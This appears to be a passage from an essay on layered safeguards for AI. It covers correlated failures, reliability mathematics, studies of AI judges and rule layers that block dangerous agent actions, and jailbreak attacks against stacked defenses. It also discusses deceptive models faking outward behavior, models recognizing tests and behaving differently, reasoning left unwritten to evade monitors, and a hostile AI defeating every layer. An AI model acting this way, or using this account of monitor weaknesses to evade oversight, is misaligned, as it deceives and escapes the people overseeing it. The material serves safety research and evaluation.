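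A funder could add rows for other methods, such as a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. This monitor doesn't need the model to have generalized well from its training, so it might catch some of the failures that threaten six of the seven techniques. It would fail if the model left its reasoning unwritten. The interpretability researcher Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, makes this kind of comparison between methods that look inside a model and methods that examine only its inputs and outputs. Nanda thinks that neither kind will be highly reliable against systems far smarter than people, barring a breakthrough. A deceptive model can fake its outward behavior, and tools that look inside can miss things or make errors even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Because these weaknesses differ, Nanda still wants to include interpretability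 as a "source of de-correlated signal".

One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that the two kinds of method might give different results more often in practice than in research, because companies work hard to make their models sound friendly. A commercial model may therefore be better at giving reassuring answers than the models researchers build for experiments, and its internal activity could be a more reliable guide than its answers. Another commenter, who works on controlling AI systems that may be hostile, expects that people may not be able to rely on written reasoning in the models that most need control, and so concentrates on other measures.

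The table also needs columns for dependencies that the methods share outside the model. OscarD gives the example of a security system whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run on one power supply. AI safeguards can similarly share a computing cluster, a software library or a small team. Dung and Mai mention that every technique depends on people who write safety code and on physical devices that can break, but they don't include a column for this. A column for a shared dependency is often easier to fill in than one for early deception, because an engineer can check today whether two monitors run on the same server.

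### Funding the method with different weaknesses

Dung and Mai conclude that funders should often favor a technique whose failures don't correlate with those of other techniques over one that fails less but duplicates existing protection.

Suppose existing defenses stop 600 of every 1,000 potential catastrophes, and a funder can develop one of two new methods. The stronger one would stop 600 on its own, but the existing defenses already stop 540 of those, so it adds only 60. The weaker one would stop only 300 on its own, but it works independently of the existing defenses, so it would stop 30% of the 400 they miss. That is 120, twice as many as the stronger method adds. If the risk without any defenses is 20%, the existing defenses reduce it to 8%. Adding the stronger method would reduce it to 6.8%, and adding the weaker one would reduce it to 5.6%.

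In the railway experiment, code checking was the better single method, missing 42.6% of the faults against 48.3% for testing. After one code check, though, a second would reduce the share of missed faults to 24.4%, while a round of testing would reduce it to 18.9%.

The rule holds often, but not always. Littlewood and colleagues proved that if two methods are equally good when used twice, using one of each always beats using either of them twice, provided that the methods differ in which faults they find hard. When one method is better than the other, the proof no longer applies, and even methods with opposite weaknesses may do worse together than two rounds of the better one. In the example with 1,000 cases, if the weaker method stopped only 10% of the cases that reached it, it would stop 40 more, while a second round of the stronger method would stop 60 more. A commenter on OscarD's post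 compared defense in depth with methods that weak to trying to stop a tank with a line of six children.

The effort a method takes also matters. Nanda values interpretability because its weaknesses differ from those of other methods, but wouldn't choose it first for early powerful systems, since monitoring their written reasoning looks like an easier gain.

Funders rarely have the number that the rule requires, because researchers usually report how well a method works by itself. By that measure, the stronger method in the example would look twice as good as the weaker one. To follow the rule, funders could ask applicants to test their methods on the cases that existing safeguards miss.

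## Measuring how often safeguards fail together

Researchers can measure what a second safeguard adds by running both safeguards on the same dangerous cases and counting how many get past both. Software engineers ran a well-known experiment of this kind in the 1980s, and two studies in 2026 applied the idea to AI safeguards.

### Correlation and the effective number of layers

Suppose two layers miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of the dangerous cases. The fraction that both miss is exactly:

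P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate at which both layers would fail if their misses were independent. The second term adjusts that rate using ρ, the correlation between the two layers' misses. If ρ is 0, knowing that one layer missed a case doesn't help predict whether the other did. If ρ is 1, the two layers miss exactly the same cases. If ρ is negative, each layer tends to catch what the other misses.

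If two layers each miss 10% and their failures are independent, both miss 1%. A correlation of 0.43 adds 0.43 × 0.09, or about 3.9 points, so both miss about 4.9%. The second layer still stops about half of what gets past the first, but it would stop nine-tenths if the failures were independent.

The *effective number of layers* is how many independent layers would give the joint failure rate actually observed. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calculates it as:

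n = ln P / ln g

Here g is the typical miss rate of a single layer, which Yang takes as the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. In the example, ln 0.049 / ln 0.1 is about 1.3, so the two layers together catch as much as about 1.3 independent layers would.

The number is easy to misread when one layer is much better than the other. Suppose one layer misses 10% and the other misses 40%, including everything the first misses. The weaker layer adds nothing, yet the formula gives 1.4 layers, because the typical miss rate is 20% and the pair misses only 10%. Yang therefore reports each result alongside the number that complete overlap would give. The correlation can also mislead, since it is only 0.41 in this example despite the complete overlap.

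With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the joint failure rate. Suppose two independent layers each fail half the time, and a third fails whenever the first two both work or both fail. Any two of the three are independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time instead of the eighth that full independence would give. The only safe way to find the joint failure rate of a whole stack is to count how often all its layers fail together.

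### The experiment with 27 programs

In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each output. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the method's leading advocate, called it N-version programming. He conjectured that teams working independently would rarely make errors that appeared at the same time. Some practitioners went further and calculated reliability as if the versions failed independently.

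John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Graduate and senior undergraduate students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same requirements, which deliberately gave no advice on algorithms. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use. The average version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, and six versions never failed. But versions failed on the same inputs often enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Three versions voting together still failed much less often on average than one.

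Avizienis and several former students criticized the experiment for years. They objected that the programmers were students doing a class project, that the task was small, that nobody imposed a development method, and that 200 acceptance-test inputs per program were far too few. They believed a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered these points almost five years after first publishing the result:

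- **Students.** The UCLA experiments also used students. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a student who had none.
- **Size.** Both sides had studied small programs by industrial standards.
- **Testing.** The programmers had already tested their own work. The acceptance inputs only confirmed that each program was good enough to study. The programs also failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates.
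- **Conflicting results.** The newest UCLA experiment reported few identical faults, but it didn't publish a test of independence. Faults don't have to be identical to cause joint failures. In Knight and Leveson's programs, faults in seemingly unrelated places often caused failures on the same input.

The strongest part of the reply was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group analyzed 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and reached the same conclusion. A separate study of eight programs found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made programs fail together. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense because people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

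*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) later gave a better reason for caution about the size of the effect. Two programs can fail together even if their internal errors are independent. Suppose each program should raise an alarm if any of several conditions is true. If a program wrongly evaluates one condition as true, the mistake shows only when all the others are false, because otherwise the alarm would sound anyway. Both programs receive the same input, so these errors can show only in the same cases. If the alarm should stay silent 1% of the time, joint failures will be about 100 times as common as independence predicts. The missile task contained many such conditions, and Bishop suggests it may be close to a worst case.

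This makes it harder to generalize the size of the correlation to other software, but it doesn't show that programs fail independently. The NASA programs had little room for such masking but still failed together, mainly because several teams misunderstood the specification or the problem in the same way. In another experiment, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a nuclear reactor protection program, and every fault that remained came from gaps and ambiguities in the shared requirements. Two AI safeguards built to the same written policy on what counts as harmful could likewise share its gaps.

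### Why separate work produces shared failures

Even perfect separation between the teams wouldn't have produced independent failures. David Eckhardt and L. D. Lee explained why in a 1985 model in which some inputs are hard for everyone. They define the difficulty of an input, θ, as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If two teams work without influencing each other, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, the joint failure rate is:

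P = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the prediction for independent failures. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Independent failure is therefore an unrealistic best case in the model, even though the model assumes that the teams share nothing.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example. One kind of input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure, while four rarer kinds each cause 10% to 70% of the programs that teams might write to fail. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, they would both fail 0.0034% of the time, but they actually both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. A failure almost always means the input is a hard one, so once one program has failed, the other has a 64% chance of failing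 too.

The railway signaling study in the previous section used a version of this model that Littlewood and D. R. Miller published in 1989. Their version lets the two teams use different methods, so each method has its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two patterns, which measures how far the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If the patterns are identical, the result is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's, and if they differ, the joint failure rate falls. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two methods fail together less often than independent methods would, as the code checkers and testers did.

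For larger numbers of programs, Littlewood and Miller proved that the best plan spreads them as evenly as possible among equally good methods, provided that one working program is enough. With five programs and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. The result doesn't hold for majority voting, where a mixture of methods can do worse than a single method. So the benefit of mixing safeguards can depend on whether a developer blocks an action when any safeguard flags it or only when most do.

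Littlewood and colleagues are cautious about using either model to make predictions. Estimating how difficult an input is would require testing many independently written programs on it, and no real project has enough of them. The researchers also see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. In addition, the models describe averages over all the programs that teams might write, and any particular pair could be much better or worse than average. They conclude that nobody can assume a level of dependence and that someone has to measure it.

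### AI judges and fixed rules

Yang measured how often safeguards fail together for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as deleting a database. Some developers check each proposed action before the agent carries it out. One kind of check is a fixed rule layer, in this case 174 text patterns that software compares with the action. Another is a judge, a language model that reads the action and decides whether to allow it. Yang ran the rule layer and four judges on 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. Three of the judges were Claude models from Anthropic, and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

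| Pair | Missed by the first | Missed by the second | Predicted joint misses | Observed joint misses | Effective number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 13.4% | 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |

The judges' misses in the table have a correlation of 0.43, the figure in the first example. The pattern held across the other pairs. Under Yang's stricter way of counting misses, any two judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer plus a judge was worth about 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only about 1.65 layers and missed 3.4% of the dangerous actions. Littlewood and Miller's model would explain the difference between the two kinds of pair if actions that are hard for one language model tend to be hard for another, while a list of text patterns misses different actions.

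The two ways of counting differ in how they treat escalation, where a judge sends an action to a human reviewer. One judge escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if escalations count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. Switching between the two rules reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting escalations as catches always favored the judge that escalated most. Escalation adds no protection if the developer has no one to review the escalated actions, so a report of joint failures should state what happens to them.

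#### Judges from different developers

Yang found that using judges from different companies did little to reduce correlation. Pairing a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with each of the other four gave the equivalent of about 1.3 layers, much the same as two judges from one company. Pairing it with the rule layer gave 1.8. The GPT-5.5 judge looked slightly more independent of the Claude judges than they were of one another, but its answers were collected earlier under different conditions, and the gap shrank under the stricter count.

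Earlier work supports this. Yang cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, who found that when models from different developers both get something wrong, they agree more than half the time. Goel and colleagues found in the same year that models are worse at overseeing each other when they share more errors. Some proposals have one company's model supervise another's, but a supervisor from a different company may still make the same mistakes.

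#### What each layer added

Yang also took each of the four possible trios of judges and measured how many of the dangerous actions it missed the rule layer or the fourth judge would catch. By the stricter count, the rule layer and an average judge had similar miss rates alone, 13.9% and 13.3%. But across all four trios, the rule layer caught 86 of the missed actions, while the fourth judge caught only 22.

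How accurate a layer was when tested alone didn't predict how much it added to the stack. When Yang added rules about cloud computing, the rule layer's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the stack caught nothing new because at least some of the judges in every trio already caught everything the new rules did. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself, yet it caught nine that the trios had missed.

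Yang concludes that developers should choose layers that work in different ways and then test them together. But low correlation between the layers' failures can't make up for a weak layer. The rule layer missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set outside its intended domain.

#### How firm the result is

The contrast between rules and judges held up in several repetitions. When Yang collected the Claude judges' answers again from older versions of the models, two judges were still worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer plus a judge was still worth 1.9 to 2.2. Individual scores were much less stable. One version of Claude Sonnet missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and another missed 21. Replacing a judge with a newer version may therefore change the judge's accuracy much more than its overlap with the other judges.

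Yang doesn't claim to have shown that the rules and the judges fail independently. Each pair of rule layer and judge missed only 7 to 14 dangerous actions together by the stricter count, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Yang specified in advance a statistical test that would have supported independence, and the pairs didn't pass it. All the main cases also came from the project that built the rule layer, and its developers had added rules after seeing some of them. When Yang tested the layers on 558 risky pieces of code from another team, every layer missed most of them, and the rule layer and a judge scored only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

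### A baseline with no safeguard

A high correlation between two safeguards' failures is hard to interpret without knowing how much correlation the test itself produces. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They placed seven safeguards, one at a time, around a small language model, Vicuna, and ran the same kind of automated attack against each, using 100 harmful requests. They recorded which requests succeeded against each safeguard, and also ran the attack several times on the model without any safeguard.

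The runs without a safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, which reflects the requests, the attack and some noise in the grading. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the strongest one, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These figures are little evidence that the safeguards had serious weaknesses in common, because only five pairs were above 0.62, by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind the 0.62 average differed by up to 0.094. The pairs that included the strongest safeguard had correlations near zero, because it blocked almost everything and its results hardly varied.

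The study therefore found no pair whose correlation was distinguishable from that of repeated runs with no safeguard. The safeguards still overlapped, since a correlation of 0.62 is far from zero, but the experiment can't show that the overlap comes from the way they work.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that researchers often confuse three measurements. The first, used for the figures above, is whether the same *request* succeeds against two safeguards when the attacker can word it differently for each. The second is whether both safeguards fail on the same input, which is the only case where the formula for two layers applies. The third is the failure rate of the assembled stack, where one safeguard may change what the next one receives.

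On 800 shared inputs, four of the seven safeguards had correlations with one another close to 1, but only because they almost never intervened. When the safeguards were stacked, five combinations had enough failures to compare, and each failed more often than predicted from the safeguards' separate records. A stack of six failed on 57% of requests, compared with a predicted 47%. Yang's figures are closer to what the formula needs because every judge and the rule layer assessed the same actions, but Yang also didn't let one layer affect the next.

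### Shared design or shared difficulty

Two safeguards can fail together because they work in similar ways, or because some cases are hard for almost any safeguard. If similar design is the cause, funding a safeguard that works on a different principle should help. If some cases are hard for every available method, a new method may miss them too, and research on those cases could be a better use of funding than another safeguard.

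Both studies tried to separate the two causes. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how easily each harmful request succeeded when the model had no safeguard. Controlling for this removed 71% of the correlation among pairs of safeguards that didn't include the strongest one. On Llama 2, which refuses harmful requests much more readily, the same step removed only 34%, so the share of the correlation explained by the difficulty of the requests depends on the model.

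Yang borrowed a difficulty test from an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper. Yang scored how hard an action was for a pair of judges by counting how many other layers missed it. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on which layers the score included and how Yang counted escalations. Including the rule layer lowered the share, because its misses are a poor indicator of which actions are hard for judges.

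That last result shows a problem with the question. If other language models supply the measure of difficulty, it includes any weakness that language models have in common, so some of what looks like shared difficulty may be shared design. In Littlewood and Miller's model, how hard an input is depends on the method. Yang's rule layer worked well alongside the judges on the main set of actions, where different actions were hard for each, and much less well on the other team's code, where nearly everything was hard for both.

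A funder can use the joint failure rate alone to decide whether an existing stack needs another layer. The cause of the joint failures matters when choosing which new method to develop, because nobody can test how much a method's failures overlap with the others' before it exists.

### Carrying the results over to rare catastrophes

The safeguards in these studies fail often enough for the failures to be counted. The failures that matter most for AI safety would be rare, and a correlation too small to detect in tests can then account for most of the cases where both layers fail. The table applies the two-layer formula to pairs with equal miss rates. The middle column uses a correlation of 0.05, about the highest that Yang found between the rule layer and any of the four main judges.

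| Each layer misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss with correlation 0.05 | Both miss with correlation 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 69 | 1 in 21 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,300 |

If two layers each miss one case in a thousand, a correlation of 0.05 between their failures makes joint failures about 51 times as common as they would be if the layers failed independently. The same correlation makes little difference when each layer misses one case in ten. A test with a few hundred cases can't distinguish this correlation from zero, and nobody knows whether a correlation measured on common failures stays the same for rare ones.

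Measuring a low joint failure rate directly takes a very large number of cases. According to Littlewood and colleagues' review, showing with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 trials requires about 4,600 trials in a row without a failure, and once in 10,000 requires about 46,000. By the same calculation, once in a million would require about 4.6 million. In one of Yang's three sets of cases, the rule layer and a judge never missed the same dangerous action, but the set had only 129 dangerous actions, so the joint failure rate could still be 2%.

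Rare failures also make the correlation hard to estimate. On Llama 2, the attack without any safeguard succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, compared with about 74 on Vicuna. The three estimates of the baseline correlation were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, every pair's correlation was below the baseline, which seemed to confirm the first model's result. The third run lowered the baseline so much that the results no longer supported that conclusion.

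More cases would fix the statistics, but researchers would still have to decide which cases to use. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a reliability measurement applies only to a system in a particular environment, and that testing predicts later performance only if the test cases resemble those in use. Nobody has a representative sample of AI catastrophes. Yang's test cases were dangerous actions written in advance, and nobody revised them in response to the safeguards. Neither study covers conditions such as early deception or collusion, which Dung and Mai's table lists as threats to several methods at once.

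The evidence is therefore more useful for rejecting a claim that safeguards fail independently than for supporting one. If two judges miss the same everyday cases, a funder has good reason not to estimate the risk of catastrophe by multiplying their failure rates. If a rule layer's failures on those cases are uncorrelated with a judge's, that pair is a better choice, but the product of their failure rates is still only an optimistic estimate.

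## Finding the limit of what partial defenses can do together

Adding layers reduces risk only up to a point, because real layers share some of their failures. If they failed independently, a developer could make the risk as low as anyone liked by adding more. The *risk floor* is the risk that remains however many more partial defenses of the same kinds a developer adds. It comes partly from causes that disable every layer at once and partly from dangers that no layer addresses. Testing is also limited, because showing that a risk is tiny takes far more trials than showing that it is moderate.

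### Causes that every layer shares

Reliability engineers estimate the effect of shared causes with the *beta-factor model*, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for backup systems in nuclear reactors. They divide each layer's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every layer at the same time, and the rest happen independently. If each layer fails with probability p, the chance that all n layers fail together is approximately:

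P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared. A shared cause then disables every layer 1% of the time, and each layer fails independently another 9% of the time. Two layers fail together about 1.8% of the time (1% + 0.81%), and three about 1.1%. Adding layers reduces only the independent failures, so the combined failure rate never falls below 1%.

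The table gives the joint failure rate for layers that each fail 10% of the time.

| Number of layers | No shared failures | 1% shared | 10% shared | 50% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Any number | 0% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

When a tenth of the failures are shared, the second layer lowers the failure rate by 8.2 percentage points and the third by 0.7. All later layers together lower it by less than 0.1. A developer with three layers would gain more by making them more independent than by adding others, because halving the shared fraction β would bring the rate down to about 0.6%.

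In operating records from American reactors, shared causes accounted for roughly a tenth of redundant component failures on average. The share was nearer a twentieth for emergency diesel generators and nearer a fifth for the breakers that shut down a reactor. Engineers designed these backups to be separate, so a tenth is not a pessimistic guess for safeguards that nobody has tried to separate.

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shows how a shared cause can disable several defenses at once. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. Only one of the plant's 13 generators kept supplying power, and the fuel in three reactors melted. Some of the generators were cooled by air instead of seawater. Two of these survived the flood but were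 useless because the water had reached the electrical switchgear that connected them to the reactors. The designers had varied the generators, but most still depended on equipment that the flood could reach.

We can estimate β from how often two safeguards fail together. In Yang's tests of AI judges, two judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both. The beta-factor model fits those figures if about 47% of each judge's misses are shared, which would mean that no number of such judges could together miss less than about 4.9%. But Yang's four judges together missed only 3.4%. The model was too pessimistic because it assumes that any cause that disables two layers disables all the others too. For larger stacks, engineers can get a better estimate by adding parameters for the chance that a cause that disables two layers also disables a third, then a fourth. The floor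 on the miss rate should include only causes that defeat every layer. For Yang's judges, that floor is 3.4% or lower, but we can't tell from the data how much lower.

A floor of this sort applies to layers of the same kind, and a different kind of layer can get below it. Suppose we add a third layer to the two that fail together 1.8% of the time, and it misses half of all dangerous cases but shares no causes of failure with them. The joint failure rate falls to 0.9%. No number of additional layers of the original kind could achieve that, even though the new layer is five times as likely to fail as each of the original two. The larger stack has its own floor, set by whatever could defeat both kinds of layer.

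### Dangers that no layer addresses

Sometimes every layer works and the harm happens anyway, because it came by a route that nobody was defending. Suppose a share u of the baseline risk comes from such dangers. The residual risk is then:

R = B × (u + (1 − u) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)

In the earlier example with a 20% baseline risk, five independent defenses that each leave 80% of the risk in place reduced it to 6.6%, and fourteen reduced it to 0.9%. If a tenth of the baseline risk is not covered by any of the defenses, five reduce the total to 7.9% and fourteen to 2.8%. Adding more defenses can't reduce it below 2%, which is the uncovered part. If more than a twentieth of the baseline risk is uncovered, partial defenses can never match the 1% risk that completing the all-or-nothing agenda would leave.

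OscarD uses pandemics as an example. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, and health agencies can watch for viruses that jump from animals to people. Each measure covers a source of pandemics that the other misses, so doing only one leaves a gap however well it works. A company's monitoring of its AI models has the same kind of gap if the model weights are stolen.

Unlike a shared cause, an uncovered danger starts to shrink as soon as one defense is aimed at it. Whether that defense is the best use of the next grant depends on how much risk is left elsewhere. In the example with a tenth of the risk uncovered, a sixth general defense would lower the total by about 1.2 points, while an equally strong defense aimed at the gap would lower it by 0.4. Once ten general defenses are in place, the gap becomes the better target. In practice the switch should probably come sooner,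 because the first work on a neglected danger is often the easiest.

Estimating u is difficult in practice, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates. Anthropic makes separate claims about four routes to harm from misaligned models: reversible harm from use inside the company, irreversible harm from the same use, models that quietly do worse work across many tasks, and harm from customers' use. It concludes that catastrophic harm by the first three routes is "likely to be mitigated". For customers' use, which it considers a less likely source of catastrophe, it concludes only that mitigation is "somewhat likely". Anthropic also claims that its list of threats is sufficient. That claim concerns u, the uncovered share, and testing the existing safeguards does little to support it, because people design those tests around dangers they have already thought of.

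### How much testing can prove

A stack may be safer than anyone can demonstrate. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of dangerous cases, and researchers test it on n cases that represent those it will face. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If the researchers want no more than a 5% chance that a stack this bad would pass, they need e^(−np) to be at most 0.05. That gives:

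n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3 / p

So at 95% confidence, it takes about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000, and about 3 million to support one in a million. At the 99% confidence used in the previous section, the 3 becomes 4.6. If a single failure turns up during testing, 95% confidence takes about 4.7 / p trials.

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* spelled out the consequences for critical software. The rules for some aircraft equipment required less than one failure in a billion hours. By the formula, showing that equipment meets this requirement takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even a thousand copies running side by side would need more than three centuries.

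They also asked how well a long run without failures predicts future reliability. Suppose an observer initially treats every possible failure rate as equally likely, then watches a program run for t hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). So after a year without a failure, the observer can give only even odds that the program will run a second year without one.

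Other kinds of evidence can support stronger claims. Littlewood and Strigini considered the record of faults found and fixed, calculations based on a system's structure, and good engineering practice. Even combined, these often fell several orders of magnitude short of what the most critical uses required. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year, and called the task infeasible in their paper's title.

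The retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) corrected a common misreading of the original paper. People had often cited that paper for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini had never proposed one, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that is practical to collect. Faster computers had moved the limit by making very long simulated tests feasible. Doubt then shifted to whether the test equipment, and the method for deciding if each result counts as a failure, could be trusted. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system for Sizewell B, a British reactor, had to fail less than once in 10 million demands, and the one for a newer British design less than once in a billion.

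The formula requires even more trials for a defense that will face danger many times. Suppose a stack will meet N dangerous situations over its working life and the developer wants at most a 1% chance that it fails in any of them. The failure rate per situation must then be about 0.01 / N, so the stack has to pass about 300N trials, 300 times as many dangerous situations as it will ever meet in use. Showing that the total risk is below 10% would still take about 30N trials.

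Testing each layer separately takes far fewer trials, but it doesn't show whether the layers fail independently. Two layers that each fail once in 1,000 cases need only about 3,000 trials apiece, and if they fail independently, they fail together once in a million cases. To show that the second layer stops all but one in 1,000 of the cases that get past the first, researchers need about 3,000 cases that did get past it. Finding that many would take about 3 million dangerous cases. Searching for them deliberately would be much quicker, but the sample would no longer be representative.

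Software can easily be tested on millions of simulated cases, so with AI the number of trials is often less of a problem than whether they are representative. A model that recognizes a test and behaves well because of it can complete any number of trials without failure, but those trials provide no evidence of how it behaves in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already did something like this in 2025. Anthropic's 2026 report lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

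The same arithmetic applies to a single strong defense. Researchers on ambitious programs hope to avoid it by replacing tests with a proof or a full explanation of how the system works. Littlewood and Strigini described three choices for systems that nobody can validate to the required level. A developer can deploy the system with limited confidence or not deploy it, or society can loosen the requirement through an open political decision about risk, without overstating the technical evidence.

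### An AI that can defeat every layer

An AI system that was trying to get past its safeguards would choose where to strike, unlike a flood or a software bug, and its ability could be a shared cause of failure for all of them. OscarD compares this to computer security. Ordinary firewalls, antivirus programs and access controls keep out ordinary criminals, but they would not stop government hackers who know of flaws that nobody else has found. Adding more products of the same grade wouldn't help much. Against such an attacker, OscarD would prefer one highly secure layer.

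Suppose we rank the AI systems that might turn against their developers by ability, and each ordinary layer of defense stops all but the most capable 20%. If ability alone decides the outcome, a hundred such layers also stop all but the most capable 20%, because the same systems get past every layer. A single layer that stops all but the most capable 5% would be better than the hundred.

The result is very different if each layer also involves some luck. If the outcomes are independent, a system with an 80% chance of getting past each layer has only an 11% chance of getting past ten. At 99% per layer, it gets past all ten 90% of the time, and a developer would need 69 layers to have an even chance of stopping it. So the argument is strong when a system is almost certain to beat each layer, and much weaker when it is merely likely to. OscarD accepts that the argument is weaker in the second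 case. Layers that fail for separate reasons could be very useful even if each has only a small chance of stopping an attack, and a layer that fails may still slow the attacker down or raise an alarm.

OscarD also thinks that each added layer interacts with the others, which makes the whole harder to think about clearly and creates more places to attack. In a safety case for superintelligence (a structured argument that an AI far more capable than people is safe), OscarD would "far prefer" one strong, fairly simple argument, with steps that people can easily check, over a collection of independent but fuzzier arguments.

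Anthropic's case for its current models looks more like the collection. The company argues that these models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it hasn't noticed. It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, the training of the current models, and a direct assessment of them. Anthropic says each claim alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether together they make it "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. If models notice tests more often than Anthropic thinks, the direct assessment is too favorable, and so is the good record of earlier models to the extent that it came from similar tests.

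OscarD admits that single strong arguments are hard to find, and that an argument that seems to show a minute risk may contain an unnoticed mistake. Suppose an argument puts the risk at almost zero, but there is a 5% chance that it is wrong and the risk is actually 20%. The overall risk is then about 1%. Getting below that would require a second, independent argument.

OscarD also worries that making superintelligence want what people want may look so hard that most researchers don't really try, and build smaller defenses instead. The problem will still be there unless weaker AI systems can help solve it. OscarD thinks relying on their help is probably the main reasonable plan. A commenter objected to the whole framing, writing that safety engineers add barriers because even a great one sometimes fails, and that they don't take the principle as permission to use weak ones. OscarD replied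 that budgets are limited, so someone still has to choose between strengthening a few layers and spreading the effort across more.

### Replies from the defenders of layers

The reply that an AI wouldn't know its defenses in advance carries some weight. The AI might be unable to find out what they are without setting off an alarm, and an attacker that is unsure what it faces may not attack, or may fail when it does. The strength of the reply depends on how well developers keep the defenses secret. They also have reasons to disclose them, since outside reviewers and the public can't judge safeguards that a company won't describe.

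A stronger argument for layers is that some measures directly limit what a system can do, for example by restricting its computing power or memory. If the layers would fail together because of the system's own ability, limiting that ability lowers the floor on the risk of total failure and makes every other layer more likely to hold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hostile system is able enough to defeat every layer, and otherwise the layers all fail 1% of the time. The total risk is 10.9%. Making the layers ten times more reliable would reduce it only to 10.1%, while restrictions that halved the 10% chance would reduce it to about 6%. But such restrictions carry a safety tax.

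Some critics of layered defenses also grant that they work against AI systems within a certain range of ability. On this view, AI systems are improving gradually enough that there will be a period when they are powerful and dangerous but can't yet coordinate failures across every defense. The value of layered defenses then depends partly on how long this period lasts.

Even people who expect no current method to have a 99.9% chance of stopping a superintelligence from causing a catastrophe can support building the best set of imperfect defenses. That's because the systems that come before superintelligence could do great harm and should be much easier to oversee. Some of those systems may also do safety research that people can't. Similar reasoning is part of why the interpretability teams changed their plans.

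So a funder shouldn't judge a layer only by whether it would hold against the most capable system anyone can imagine. A method that works for two years and then stops working has still removed the risk from those two years. It may also have given people and AI systems time to develop something stronger. The reply doesn't show that anyone will use that time well, or that developers will stop when their layers no longer hold.

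### When effort makes almost no difference

A more radical objection is that partial defenses may achieve practically nothing if the starting position is bad enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this kind of argument in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a fictional conversation between Coral, a security expert, and Amber, who has invested in a company that makes trading drones. The company's head, Mr. Topaz, isn't worried about security. Amber pleads that even raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

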